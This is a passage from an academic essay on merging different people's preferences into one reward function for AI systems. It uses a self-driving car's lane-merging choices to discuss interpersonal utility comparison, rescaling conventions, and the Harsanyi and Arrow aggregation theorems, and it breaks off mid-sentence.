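Extended preferences are meant to make people's preferences comparable, but when people's extended preferences differ, those have to be merged too. *Aggregating extended preferences*, a companion paper, shows that merging them runs into a difficulty related to Arrow's impossibility theorem.

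Greaves and Lederman disagree with Robbins and think some comparisons are clearly true. If someone gives $5 so that a child in a malarial region gets a mosquito net, the donor loses far less than the child can expect to gain. The difficulty, they say, is in deriving such facts from preferences alone. If well-being consists of pleasure, we could compare brain states, and if it depends on people's objective circumstances, we could compare those. Demonstrations and preference answers contain neither, so a reward learner has only evidence about preferences and faces the same difficulty.

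### Evidence that leaves several answers open

List's position lies between scepticism and Harsanyi's confidence. List separates three claims that sceptics often run together:

- Comparisons are *underdetermined* if several incompatible ones fit all the evidence.
- They are *indeterminate* if, in addition, no fact makes one of them correct.
- They are *impossible* if we can't make them in any principled way.

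List accepts that comparisons of preference strength between people are underdetermined, even with much richer evidence than anyone is likely to have, such as complete preferences over lotteries combined with facial expressions or brain activity. But List denies that this makes the comparisons impossible.

The argument relies on an analogy with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a speaker who says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no observation of the speaker could settle which. People translate anyway, and their choices aren't arbitrary, because long-standing linguistic conventions guide them.

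List suggests two assumptions that would allow different people's utilities to be compared. The first is that certain states of affairs have the same moral significance for everybody. In the driving example, a company could decide that a dead stop on the ramp counts as 0 for every passenger and a journey without incident counts as 1. It would need both states, since one alone would fix the zero but not the unit. The second assumption is that utility has a fixed link to something observable, for instance that an equal rise in heart rate means equal distress. Both assumptions go beyond the evidence, but people can argue about them openly, which is harder to do with a default value of β.

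### How precise must the comparison be?

Some decisions need only a rough comparison. Amartya Sen's best-known example is whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer no without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with the other Romans' suffering. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observes that earlier writers had mostly assumed utilities are either fully comparable or not comparable at all, and he develops a continuum of assumptions between the two.

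We can apply this to merges x and y. Suppose each of the 100 instructors values x 1.39 points above y, each of the 400 passengers values y 0.85 points above x, and the company counts only these 500 people. If one instructor point is worth k passenger points, then choosing x over y gains the instructors a total of 139k passenger points and loses the passengers a total of 340. So x has the higher total only if k is above about 2.4.

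If the company is confident that k is between 0.5 and 2, merge y wins at every value in that range, so nobody has to specify k. If it thinks k could be as high as 3, the comparison doesn't settle which merge is better.

When Sen's approach gives no verdict, a car on a ramp still has to do something. Someone also has to choose the range. But the approach shows when a disagreement about k matters. It also suggests that a company that has set every β to the same value could easily check whether the ranking changes when those values vary within a plausible range.

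### Fixing the scale by convention

Another response is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale. The *equal-range* convention, also called the zero–one rule, gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Adding up these utilities is called *relative utilitarianism*, a rule the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens justified axiomatically in 1999. The *equal-variance* convention divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, so that everyone's utilities have the same typical spread.

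The two conventions can select different options. Suppose Ann and Ben have the following utilities for four merges. Both sets already run from 0 to 1, so the equal-range convention leaves them unchanged. The equal-variance convention divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.43 for Ann and 0.50 for Ben.

| Merge | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Total with equal range | Total with equal variance |
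|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Scaling Ann's and Ben's utilities to equal range selects merge 2, and scaling them to equal variance selects merge 1. Ann loves one merge and hardly distinguishes the other three, so her utilities have a smaller standard deviation than Ben's. Equalizing variance divides by the standard deviation, which gives her favourite more weight.

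Both conventions also depend on which options are on the list. If the company adds an exact copy of merge 1, the car can do nothing new, but Ann's favourite becomes less exceptional. The standard deviations change to 0.482 for Ann and 0.490 for Ben. The equal-variance totals become 2.07 for merge 1 and 2.14 for merge 2, so merge 2 wins.

Copies don't affect equal range, but extreme options do. Suppose the company adds a fifth merge that gives Ann 0 and Ben −1. Ben's utilities now run from −1 to 1, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 halves the differences between them. The totals become 1.5 for merge 1 and 1.05 for merge 2, so merge 1 now wins because of an added option that neither Ann nor Ben would choose.

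Hausman avoids dependence on the company's list by using everything a person has ever conceived of. His argument for equal range also needs no premise about fairness. It starts from the theory that a person's welfare is the extent to which their preferences are satisfied. If two people are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. The same reasoning applies at the top. So on this theory, equal range is the only correct comparison if each person's preferences have a cardinal representation with a highest and a lowest value.

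Hausman doesn't recommend the result. It counts people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off, because any actual situation lies further below the best they can imagine. Two people at the same point in their rankings also often don't seem equally well off. Hausman concludes that preference satisfaction is the wrong theory of welfare. In a 1996 critical note on Hausman's article, Ruth Weintraub replied that the arguments for equal range as the only possible comparison fail. Weintraub added that other plausible theories of welfare would be refuted too if failing to permit acceptable comparisons were enough to refute one.

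The intuitive objection is that equal range gives a car passenger who is terrified of small gaps the same maximum influence over the choice of merge as one who only slightly prefers large gaps. Equal variance does much the same. The defence is that equal influence is fair, or at least hard to abuse, when nobody can verify claims of terror. That may be a good reason to treat people this way, but neither convention measures how strongly they feel.

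### Conventions that arrive by accident

Engineers often fix the scale of a reward function to keep training stable, not to compare people. The rescaling in the Atari study was an equal-variance convention of this kind, and it was harmless as long as the program learned only one reward function. If a company learns separate reward functions for different people and then adds them up, the same rescaling becomes a comparison of how strong those people's preferences are.

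Robot learners that use weighted sums of features often restrict the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a company rescales each person's weights to a length of exactly 1. In the running example, a passenger gives 0.2 points per metre of space and −0.5 per second of delay, while an instructor gives 0.1 and −1. The passenger's weights have a length of 0.54 and the instructor's 1.00. Rescaling therefore raises the passenger's preference for merge A from 2 points to 3.7, but leaves the instructor's preference for B at 0.5.

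This comparison depends on the units the company uses to measure space. If it uses tens of metres, the weights on space become 2 and 1, and the lengths become 2.06 and 1.41. The passenger then prefers A by 0.97 and the instructor prefers B by 0.35. For one passenger and four instructors with unchanged preferences about driving, the original rewards give a tie, rescaling with metres favours A, and rescaling with tens of metres favours B.

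### Asking people how much they care

The company could ask its passengers to rate each merge from 0 to 100 instead of inferring the strength of their preferences from choices. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) explain in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* why a shared rating scale doesn't make people's ratings comparable. One annotator may give only scores between 0 and 10, and another only scores between 90 and 100. If they judge different merges, the second annotator's merges will score higher whatever their quality. Converting each annotator's scores to a common mean and standard deviation doesn't necessarily solve the problem because, by the reasoning above, it adopts equal variance.

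Averaging whole-number ratings can also misrepresent a single person's preferences. Suppose Ann's utilities run from 0 to 5 and she rounds each of them up to the next whole star. One car always gives her merges worth 2.0, which she rates two stars. Another gives her merges worth 1.1 half the time and 2.1 the other half, which she rates two and three stars. The second car gets a higher average rating (2.5 versus 2) even though its average utility is lower (1.6 versus 2.0).

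Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on a result by Craig Boutilier to say when averaging across people works. All annotators must agree on the best and worst outcomes and assign the same two numbers to them. This may hold in machine translation, where researchers can show everyone a correct and an incorrect reference translation. It is unlikely to hold for stories, because many are good and readers differ about them. Merging is more like storytelling in this respect. If instructors think merge B is best and passengers think merge A is best, no shared example can mark the top of the scale.

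In one method for open-ended tasks, annotators look at samples from two systems and estimate the probability that they would prefer one system to the other. In a test on stories by four versions of the language model GPT-3 and by human writers, this method recovered all five preferences expected from earlier research, while averaged ratings recovered only two. Probabilities are easy to average across people because everyone uses the same scale from 0 to 1. But they measure how often a person would prefer something, so an answer of 90% counts the same whether or not the person cares much about the difference.

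### Paying for a better answer

Money is a scale that people already share. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one chatbot reply with another. They then fit a reward function so that the difference in reward between two replies matches the stated amount as closely as possible, and train the chatbot to earn a high average reward.

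Whitfill and Slocum were motivated by a gap in ordinary preference answers, which record which reply a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the wording of two harmless replies. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always find the most preferred model. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength from how often people choose a reply, but nearly everyone will reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the two corrections can look equally important.

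Five annotators gave more than 25,000 valuations, and they reported that each took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a simple choice. The valuations seem sensible. In one pair, replacing a reply that was only a spreadsheet error message with a real answer was worth 6.34. In another, both replies were accurate but one was more informative, and the improvement was worth 0.13. The valuations also carry information that choices lack, since a model trained on them predicted new valuations with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons.

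Willingness to pay is less useful for comparing people, because a pound is worth less to someone who has many. Suppose Ann earns £20,000 and would pay £1 for merge A, while Ben earns £200,000 and would pay £5 for merge B. Measured in money, Ben's preference is stronger. But if the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income, Ann's £1 represents twice as much utility as Ben's £5. Greaves and Lederman call it highly implausible that an extra dollar makes the same difference to everyone's well-being. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) cites work by economists showing that averaging people's monetary gains in policy analysis implicitly gives more weight to those with high incomes.

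Whitfill and Slocum divide the amounts each annotator says they would pay by that annotator's standard deviation. If Ben offers ten times as much as Ann for everything, this removes the difference, whether he offers more because he is richer or because he cares ten times as much. Corrected this way, willingness to pay becomes another convention that gives everyone's preferences equal variance. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that utility is linear in money, and the annotators did not actually pay the amounts they stated.

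Much of this may not matter for their purpose. They say explicitly that they are optimising a single preference, the developer's, rather than combining the preferences of different people. The annotators' answers then serve only to estimate how important an improvement is to the developer. A company that used the method to settle a conflict between instructors and passengers would need to compare the strength of the two groups' preferences, which this interpretation avoids.

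### Settling for the right order

We can sometimes learn which option has the higher average reward without learning by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) developed a method for this in *The Sign Estimator*. They first show that the standard Bradley–Terry fit distorts averages. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the differences between the options follow a bell curve, the fitted weights point in the direction of a weighted average of people's own weights, in which people whose answers are less predictable count for more. With a single feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, someone who cares ten times as much as another person has only about 1.9 times the influence under their formula.

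The remedy assumes that deviations from the average reward are symmetric, meaning each deviation is as common as its opposite. Let t be the average reward of the left option minus that of the right, and let e be one person's deviation from this difference. The share of people who choose the left option is the average of σ(t + e) over everyone, where σ is the logistic function. If t = 0, opposite deviations cancel and the share is exactly one-half. The share rises with t, so under symmetry the majority always chooses the option with the higher average reward.

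The Sign Estimator therefore selects the reward function that puts the preferred option ahead in as many answers as possible, instead of one that matches the percentages. In a test on simulated annotators modelled on real users, it reduced the angle between the learned and the true average weights from 63° to 41°. The learned reward disagreed with the population's average preference in 8% of comparisons, down from 12%. These annotators didn't have to satisfy the symmetry assumption, which makes the improvement more convincing.

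Without symmetry, the Sign Estimator is not guaranteed to pick the option with the higher average reward. Aouad and colleagues give an example that resembles the earlier case of 20 people who cared ten times as much as the other 80. The option preferred by the majority, who care less, has the lower average reward but still wins more than half of the answers, so the Sign Estimator would pick it, as the standard method does.

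The method also doesn't resolve the ambiguity between β and reward. Aouad and colleagues assume that the noise in every person's choices has the same scale, which amounts to giving everyone the same β. They therefore aim to recover an average of rewards measured in units of each person's own noise. If instructors choose more consistently than passengers without caring more, this average gives the instructors' preferences too much weight, even if it is estimated perfectly.

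Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey recommend considering the median monetary gain from a policy alongside the average, partly because the median, unlike the average, requires no comparison of how strongly different people feel. Whether the median gain is positive depends only on whether more people gain or lose. For a choice between two merges, this amounts to a majority vote in which a terrified passenger's vote counts the same as an indifferent instructor's.

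## What do the aggregation theorems allow?

A majority vote can settle a choice between two merges, but a car that plans under uncertainty needs a reward function it can meaningfully average over possible outcomes. Harsanyi, who defended comparisons between people, also proved the best-known theorem about deriving such a function for a group from its members. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he argued that if a group's preferences are consistent and respect its members' preferences, the group must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

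### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so a utility function u_i represents them.
- The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy the same conditions, so a utility function u_G represents them.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. This condition is called *Pareto indifference*.

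It follows that

u_G = w_1 × u_1 + w_2 × u_2 + … + w_n × u_n + constant

with the same weights for every outcome and every lottery. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sees a use for them: if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent, the group may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. To get positive weights, we need *strong Pareto*, which adds that the group must prefer one lottery to another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

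The proof represents each lottery by the list of the members' expected utilities. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same list are equally good for the group, so the group's utility depends only on the list. Mixing two lotteries half and half gives a list halfway between theirs. Because the group follows expected utility, the mixture's group utility is also halfway between theirs. A function of the list that has this property for all such mixtures must be a weighted sum of the list's entries plus a constant.

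Suppose all instructors share one utility function and all passengers share another, so each group counts as one person. The car can merge immediately into a small gap (a), wait for a large gap (b) or take a medium gap (c).

| Outcome | Instructors | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A fourth outcome, d, is worth 0.5 to instructors and 0.3 to passengers. A coin toss between a and b gives each group an expected utility of 0.5, as does a coin toss between c and d. Both groups are therefore indifferent between the two tosses, so the company must be too, which means that u_G(a) + u_G(b) = u_G(c) + u_G(d). The company's utilities for a, b and c therefore determine its utility for d. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove the general theorem by removing such dependent outcomes one at a time. They note that Harsanyi's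 original proof contains a mistake, which led later writers to supply their own proofs.

The theorem excludes some attractive rules. Suppose the only choices are a, b and a merge e worth 0.45 to each group. A company that wants to protect whichever group does worse would choose e, but no weighted sum with positive weights ranks e first. Both groups would prefer a coin toss between a and b to e, because the toss gives them 0.5 each. But a company that follows expected utility can't rank the toss above both a and b.

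### Any weights will do

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Let α be the weight on the instructors' utility and 1 − α the weight on the passengers'. Outcome a then scores α, b scores 1 − α, and c scores 0.7 − 0.2α. The passengers' favourite (b) wins when α is below 0.375, the instructors' favourite (a) wins when α is above 0.583, and the medium gap (c) wins in between. All three choices are compatible with Harsanyi's premises.

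Equal weights have no definite meaning until the company has fixed how the two scales compare. On the original scales, equal weights select c, with a score of 0.6 against 0.5 for the others. Multiplying the passengers' utilities by 10 changes none of their preferences, even over lotteries, but their utilities become 0, 10 and 7. The equally weighted scores are then 0.5 for a, 5 for b and 3.75 for c, so b wins. This is the same as choosing α = 1/11 on the original scales.

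### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Harsanyi thought the theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem is "primarily a representation theorem". Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes how people choose between lotteries, and Sen saw no reason it should also measure how well off they are.

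In the example, the passengers' utility of 0.7 for c means they would accept c in place of a lottery with a 70% chance of b and a 30% chance of a. Perhaps they accept it partly because they dislike gambling, and c gives them only 40% of the benefit of moving from a to b. With equal weights, c would then have an average well-being of 0.45, below the 0.5 of both a and b, so adding well-being would reject c even though adding utilities selects it.

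John Weymark formalized the objection in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He traces it to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is about the order of lotteries, whereas utilitarianism needs cardinal utility. We could represent the same preferences by, say, the cube of expected utility. The lotteries would keep their order, but the group's function would no longer be a weighted sum of the members' functions. On this view, the weighted sum reflects a convenient way of writing preferences down.

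Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted people to choose exactly as utilitarians do while refusing to call the quantity they maximise welfare. Harsanyi called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had good reason to. Before decision theory, Greaves suggests, words such as "well-being" didn't pick out one precise scale. Nineteenth-century utilitarians could say that c was better for a passenger than a, but their concept may not have settled whether c was 40% or 70% of the way from a to b. If so, Harsanyi made a vague idea precise rather than confusing two precise ones. Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem supports only *weighted* utilitarianism, in which some people's well-being may count for more than others'.

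Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen with a proof. They imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, measured without reference to gambles, and suppose that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities also represents the observer's ranking. If people's preferences are varied enough, both sums can represent the same ranking only if each person's well-being is their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, up to the choice of zero and unit.

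This seems a good answer to Sen for anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions, but Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that people may reject those conditions. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group that doesn't mind which of two people gets a benefit might still reasonably prefer tossing a coin to choosing one of them directly. A company that weights the two groups equally is indifferent between a and b, so under expected utility it can't prefer a coin toss between them, even on grounds of fairness.

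A car company needs to answer Sen's objection if it claims that its reward function maximises well-being, but it can avoid much of this dispute by claiming only that the function is consistent and respects unanimous preferences.

### What Arrow's theorem leaves out

Harsanyi's theorem takes one set of preferences as given. Kenneth Arrow asked for a rule that would work whatever people's preferences turned out to be. Arrow's theorem says that, with at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

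- It produces a complete ranking without circles for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

The standard way to fit a reward function to preference answers follows Borda's rule, which fails the independence condition. Majority voting on every pair satisfies the condition but can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

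Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with cardinal utilities doesn't escape Arrow's impossibility result if we can't compare utilities between people. Each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, so any two numbers in the right order describe a passenger's preference between two merges equally well. Under the independence condition, the rule may use only the utilities of the two merges it is ranking, and these show only which merge each person prefers, as the rankings already did.

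The company can rank merges without violating any of the four conditions if it can compare utility across people. Comparable differences let it rank merges by total utility, and comparable levels let it rank them by the utility of whoever is worst off.

Another way out is to relax independence and use information about other options. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey point out that Harsanyi drops the independence condition as well as assuming expected utility. Peitler and Schlag defend relaxing it with an example by David Pearce. Four of five children prefer x to y, because x gives each of them 1,001 toys and y only 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If we count only who prefers x to y, x wins four to one. To see how little the four children lose under y, we have to compare the lost toy with something else, such as their own deaths, even though they die under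 neither option.

Peitler and Schlag weaken independence just enough to allow such context. The group must still follow expected utility, satisfy strong Pareto and treat people alike regardless of name. Peitler and Schlag prove that if there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, only relative utilitarianism meets all these conditions. It scales each person's utilities to the same range and adds them with equal weights.

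The equal weights in the merging example come from symmetry. Outcome a is best for instructors and worst for passengers, and b is the reverse. Swapping the names of the groups and the labels of the two outcomes leaves the situation unchanged, so an impartial company must be indifferent between a and b. So α must be 0.5, and c wins. Multiplying the passengers' utilities by 10 no longer matters, because the rule undoes the scaling.

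The theorem derives equal weights from impartiality, but the company would still have to choose between two versions of the rule. To satisfy Arrow's independence condition in full, it must measure each person's best and worst among the merges available at that moment. To ensure that adding or removing available merges never changes how the rest compare, it must use all the merges that could ever arise. A passenger who hardly cares which of the available merges is chosen has full influence under the first version but little under the second.

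### Does a hybrid learner meet the premises?

A hybrid learner multiplies the likelihoods of different people's data, and the logarithm of that product is a sum of log-likelihoods. This sum differs from the sum of utilities that Harsanyi recommends, because a log-likelihood measures how well a candidate reward function explains a person's data rather than that person's utility for an outcome.

The premise about the group is the easiest to meet, since a car trained to maximise expected reward follows expected utility. The premise about individuals is harder to check. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between lotteries, whereas the Bradley–Terry model estimates differences in utility from how often people choose the worse option. If passengers pick b over a in 73% of comparisons and c over a in 67%, the learner puts c 0.7 of the way from a to b. These comparisons don't show whether passengers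 would accept a 70% chance of b, and otherwise a, in exchange for c, and they might insist on a 90% chance of b.

Pareto indifference can fail even when both groups behave exactly as the learner assumes. Suppose a is worth 4 to instructors and 0 to passengers, b is worth 0 to instructors and 4 to passengers, and a third merge, m, is worth 2 to both. Everyone is then indifferent between m and a coin toss between a and b. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of instructors and passengers, all with β = 1. Each instructor demonstrates one merge, and each passenger compares all three pairs once. With data in the expected proportions, the best-fitting shared reward is −0.12 for a, 0 for m and 0.70 for b. The coin toss has an expected reward of 0.29, so the learned reward ranks it above m despite everyone's indifference. Any weighted sum of the two groups' utilities would put m exactly halfway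 between a and b.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that such a failure weakens Harsanyi's conclusion gradually. If the group's utilities for two lotteries differ by at most ε whenever everyone is indifferent between them, then the group's utility function is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The converse also holds. In the example, the largest violation is 0.29, so the learned reward lies within about 0.15 of a weighted sum. That error is noticeable but not huge, since the gap between the best and worst merge is 0.82.

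The company can use the result to check how far its merged reward is from a weighted sum if it has estimated each group's utilities separately, but the check doesn't improve the weights. In the example, the closest weighted sum favours passengers, who supplied three answers each while instructors supplied one demonstration.

Tilting a base policy comes closer to Harsanyi's formula. If the instructors share a reward function r_D and follow the Boltzmann formula with coefficient β_D, a policy that imitates them is proportional to exp(β_D × r_D). Tilting by the passengers' reward r_P gives

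π(y) is proportional to exp(β_D × r_D(y) + λ × r_P(y))

The exponent is a weighted sum of the two groups' rewards, with weights β_D and λ. But the policy samples from these probabilities, so it doesn't always take the best option. With the utilities in the table and both weights equal to 1, it takes c 38% of the time and a and b 31% each. A group that maximized expected utility with these weights would always take c. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't justify using β_D and λ as the weights.

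Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey offer a different foundation for policies that choose at random, by applying the Pareto idea to choice probabilities. If everyone would choose one option more often than another, the planner must too, and the same holds for any other statement about probabilities on which everyone agrees. They prove that the planner must then use a weighted average of people's choice rules. In the merging example, the planner could let an instructor decide on half of the trips and a passenger on the other half. This doesn't require comparing how strongly people feel. But if each reliably picks their favourite, the car takes option a on half of the trips and option b on the other half, and never takes the compromise c.

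### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of each action. This is plausible for a coin toss but less so for how a lorry driver will react, and demonstrations depend on what the demonstrator expects to happen.

Suppose the car can either wait or move towards a gap in front of a lorry. If the lorry brakes, the car merges ahead of it. If not, the car has to drop back and merge behind. Instructors value merging ahead at 1 and merging behind at −1, and passengers have the opposite values. Waiting is worth 0 to both, and moving towards the gap causes a jolt worth −0.1 to both. Instructors are 90% sure that the lorry will brake, and passengers are 90% sure that it won't. Each group therefore expects 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 from moving towards the gap, so both prefer it to waiting.

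If the company averages the groups' values with equal weights, merging ahead and merging behind both score 0 before counting the jolt and −0.1 after. The company then prefers to wait, whatever probability it assigns to the lorry's braking, which goes against the groups' unanimous preference. The groups agreed on the action only because their disagreements about the facts and the goal cancelled out.

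Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that a group that merges beliefs and values separately can't always respect unanimous preferences unless it puts one person in charge. Philippe Mongin reached a related conclusion in the 1990s without assuming that the group merges beliefs and values separately. As Nascimento explains, if people's beliefs and tastes are sufficiently varied, a group that follows expected utility and respects unanimous preferences must take both its beliefs and its tastes from a single member. Harsanyi's sum combines each person's probabilities with that person's own utilities, and in general no single set of probabilities and single utility function can reproduce the total.

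Nascimento's approximate version softens the conclusion when people want nearly the same thing. If everyone's utilities are within ε/2 of one person's, the group can average all their beliefs and use that person's utilities, and its evaluation of any plan is off by at most ε/2. So instructors and passengers who agree about what makes a good merge can pool their beliefs about lorries with little error. If they want opposite outcomes, as in the example, the guarantee doesn't help.

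Many theorists respond by no longer requiring a group to follow every unanimous preference. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group need only respect unanimous preferences where everyone agrees on the probabilities. The company could then decide to wait without breaking any rule. Pitis similarly suggests evaluating everyone's goals with one set of probabilities, such as those of the system that will act. That seems right for a car with good data on how lorries behave.

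To do this, the company has to separate what people want from what they expect, which is difficult with demonstrations. Suppose traffic data show that lorries brake in only 10% of such cases. If the learner's model assumes that instructors know this, it will infer from their heading for the gap that they prefer the usual result, which is merging behind. This reverses their actual preference and makes them appear to agree with the passengers. Preference answers are less prone to this error when passengers watch recordings of completed merges, because they don't have to guess how the manoeuvre will end.

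### When people discount the future differently

Trouble can also arise when people agree on the facts but differ in patience. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step of delay and 0.81 after two. The reward at each step is usually *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the current situation and action.

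Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that has to choose between work and play every day. One objective gives 0.5 for each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other gives 0.3 for each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives these values:

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
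| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the agent faces the same calculation tomorrow, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

The theorem by Pitis says that this can't be fixed by a better choice of weights. It takes Harsanyi's premises and adds *dynamic consistency*, which requires that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. It also requires that the rule work for any individual preferences and that everyone's preferences have some influence. For two people with weights w_1 and w_2, these conditions imply

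w_1 × γ_1 = w_1 × γ_group and w_2 × γ_2 = w_2 × γ_group

Since neither weight is zero, both people must have the same discount factor as the group. If their discount factors differ, no Markovian reward built from their Markovian rewards meets all the conditions.

The remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after the first day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. On the second day, another day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. It needs to store only one extra number per person.

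This consistency means that the work objective's relative weight grows by a factor of 1.8 each day, so after ten days it is more than 350 times as large as play's. The more patient person eventually decides almost everything. Pitis proposes letting the weights drift back towards their starting values, which gives later preferences more influence but makes choices less consistent.

A merge takes seconds, so the problem hardly arises there unless people discount very steeply. It matters more for a household robot that serves a couple for years, another of Pitis's examples. Pitis notes that earlier work on combining tasks in reinforcement learning assumed equal discount factors without justification. A hybrid learner that fits one reward with one discount factor makes the same assumption, so it may mistake an impatient demonstrator for someone who doesn't care about long-term results.

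### Should AI alignment rely on Harsanyi?

AI alignment researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that a system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* as the usual technical argument for merging preferences, but they reject merged preferences as the goal of alignment.

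One objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare, but annotators often answer other questions. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories and still think, all things considered, that it shouldn't. When annotators judge whether a reply is harmful, they apply a standard rather than report what they would like for themselves. If most of them fail to notice a certain kind of discrimination, adding up their answers builds that mistake into the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving some people a veto in such cases, or relying more on those whom the harm would affect.

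This applies to merging demonstrations with preference answers. An instructor's demonstration may show what the instructor considers professionally correct, while a passenger's answer may show what felt comfortable. Even if the company could add the two on a common scale, the total wouldn't measure anyone's welfare.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always compare their options. Harsanyi's first premise requires complete preferences, but a passenger may be unable to say whether a smoother ride is worth a longer wait. Weighted sums can still be used when preferences are incomplete. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent an undecided person by a set of utility functions. The person prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high. They require that if nobody considers one lottery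 at least as good as another, neither does the group. Under a mild further assumption, they prove that for every way of picking one utility function from each person's set, the group's set contains a weighted sum of those picked. The company then has a range of reward functions, and what the car should do may depend on which one it uses.

Other objections are practical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that no system could compute what is best for all of humanity by this standard, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial one. These objections count against a single AI that plans for everybody, but only weakly against a company that wants to weigh two groups' wishes about merging.

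Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people concerned negotiate standards for each role an AI system fills. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. Such standards are easier to discuss than a table of utilities, and they can protect people whom maximizing total utility would sacrifice. People may not agree on standards, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people would hypothetically accept, and that each party can use its own system where it hardly affects outsiders. But a merging car does affect outsiders, and the rules of the road permit both merging quickly into a small gap and waiting for a larger one.

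The two approaches are compatible if instructors, passengers and other road users first agree on what the car must never do, and then on how to trade off space against delay in the remaining cases. If they want those trade-offs to be consistent under risk and to respect unanimous preferences, and if they agree on the probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem implies that they are choosing a set of weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but it gives these groups a reason to negotiate them openly instead of letting them depend on how many demonstrations and answers the company happened to collect.

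## Which population does the merged reward represent?

Before anyone negotiates weights for the instructors and passengers, the company has to know whom each group represents. The 100 instructors and 400 passengers who chose between merges x and y are the *people sampled*. The *people affected* also include the lorry driver whose gap the car takes and everyone else on the motorway. The *target population* is the group whose preferences the company wants the reward function to represent. It could be the company's paying customers, all road users or all adults in the country.

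The people sampled are rarely a cross-section of the people affected. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) recommends that labellers include members of the groups the model will affect where people might disagree about the right behaviour. The 21 labellers in that project who answered a voluntary demographic survey had a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be white and American.

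### The population implied by the data

When a learner pools everyone's choices, the share for merge x is

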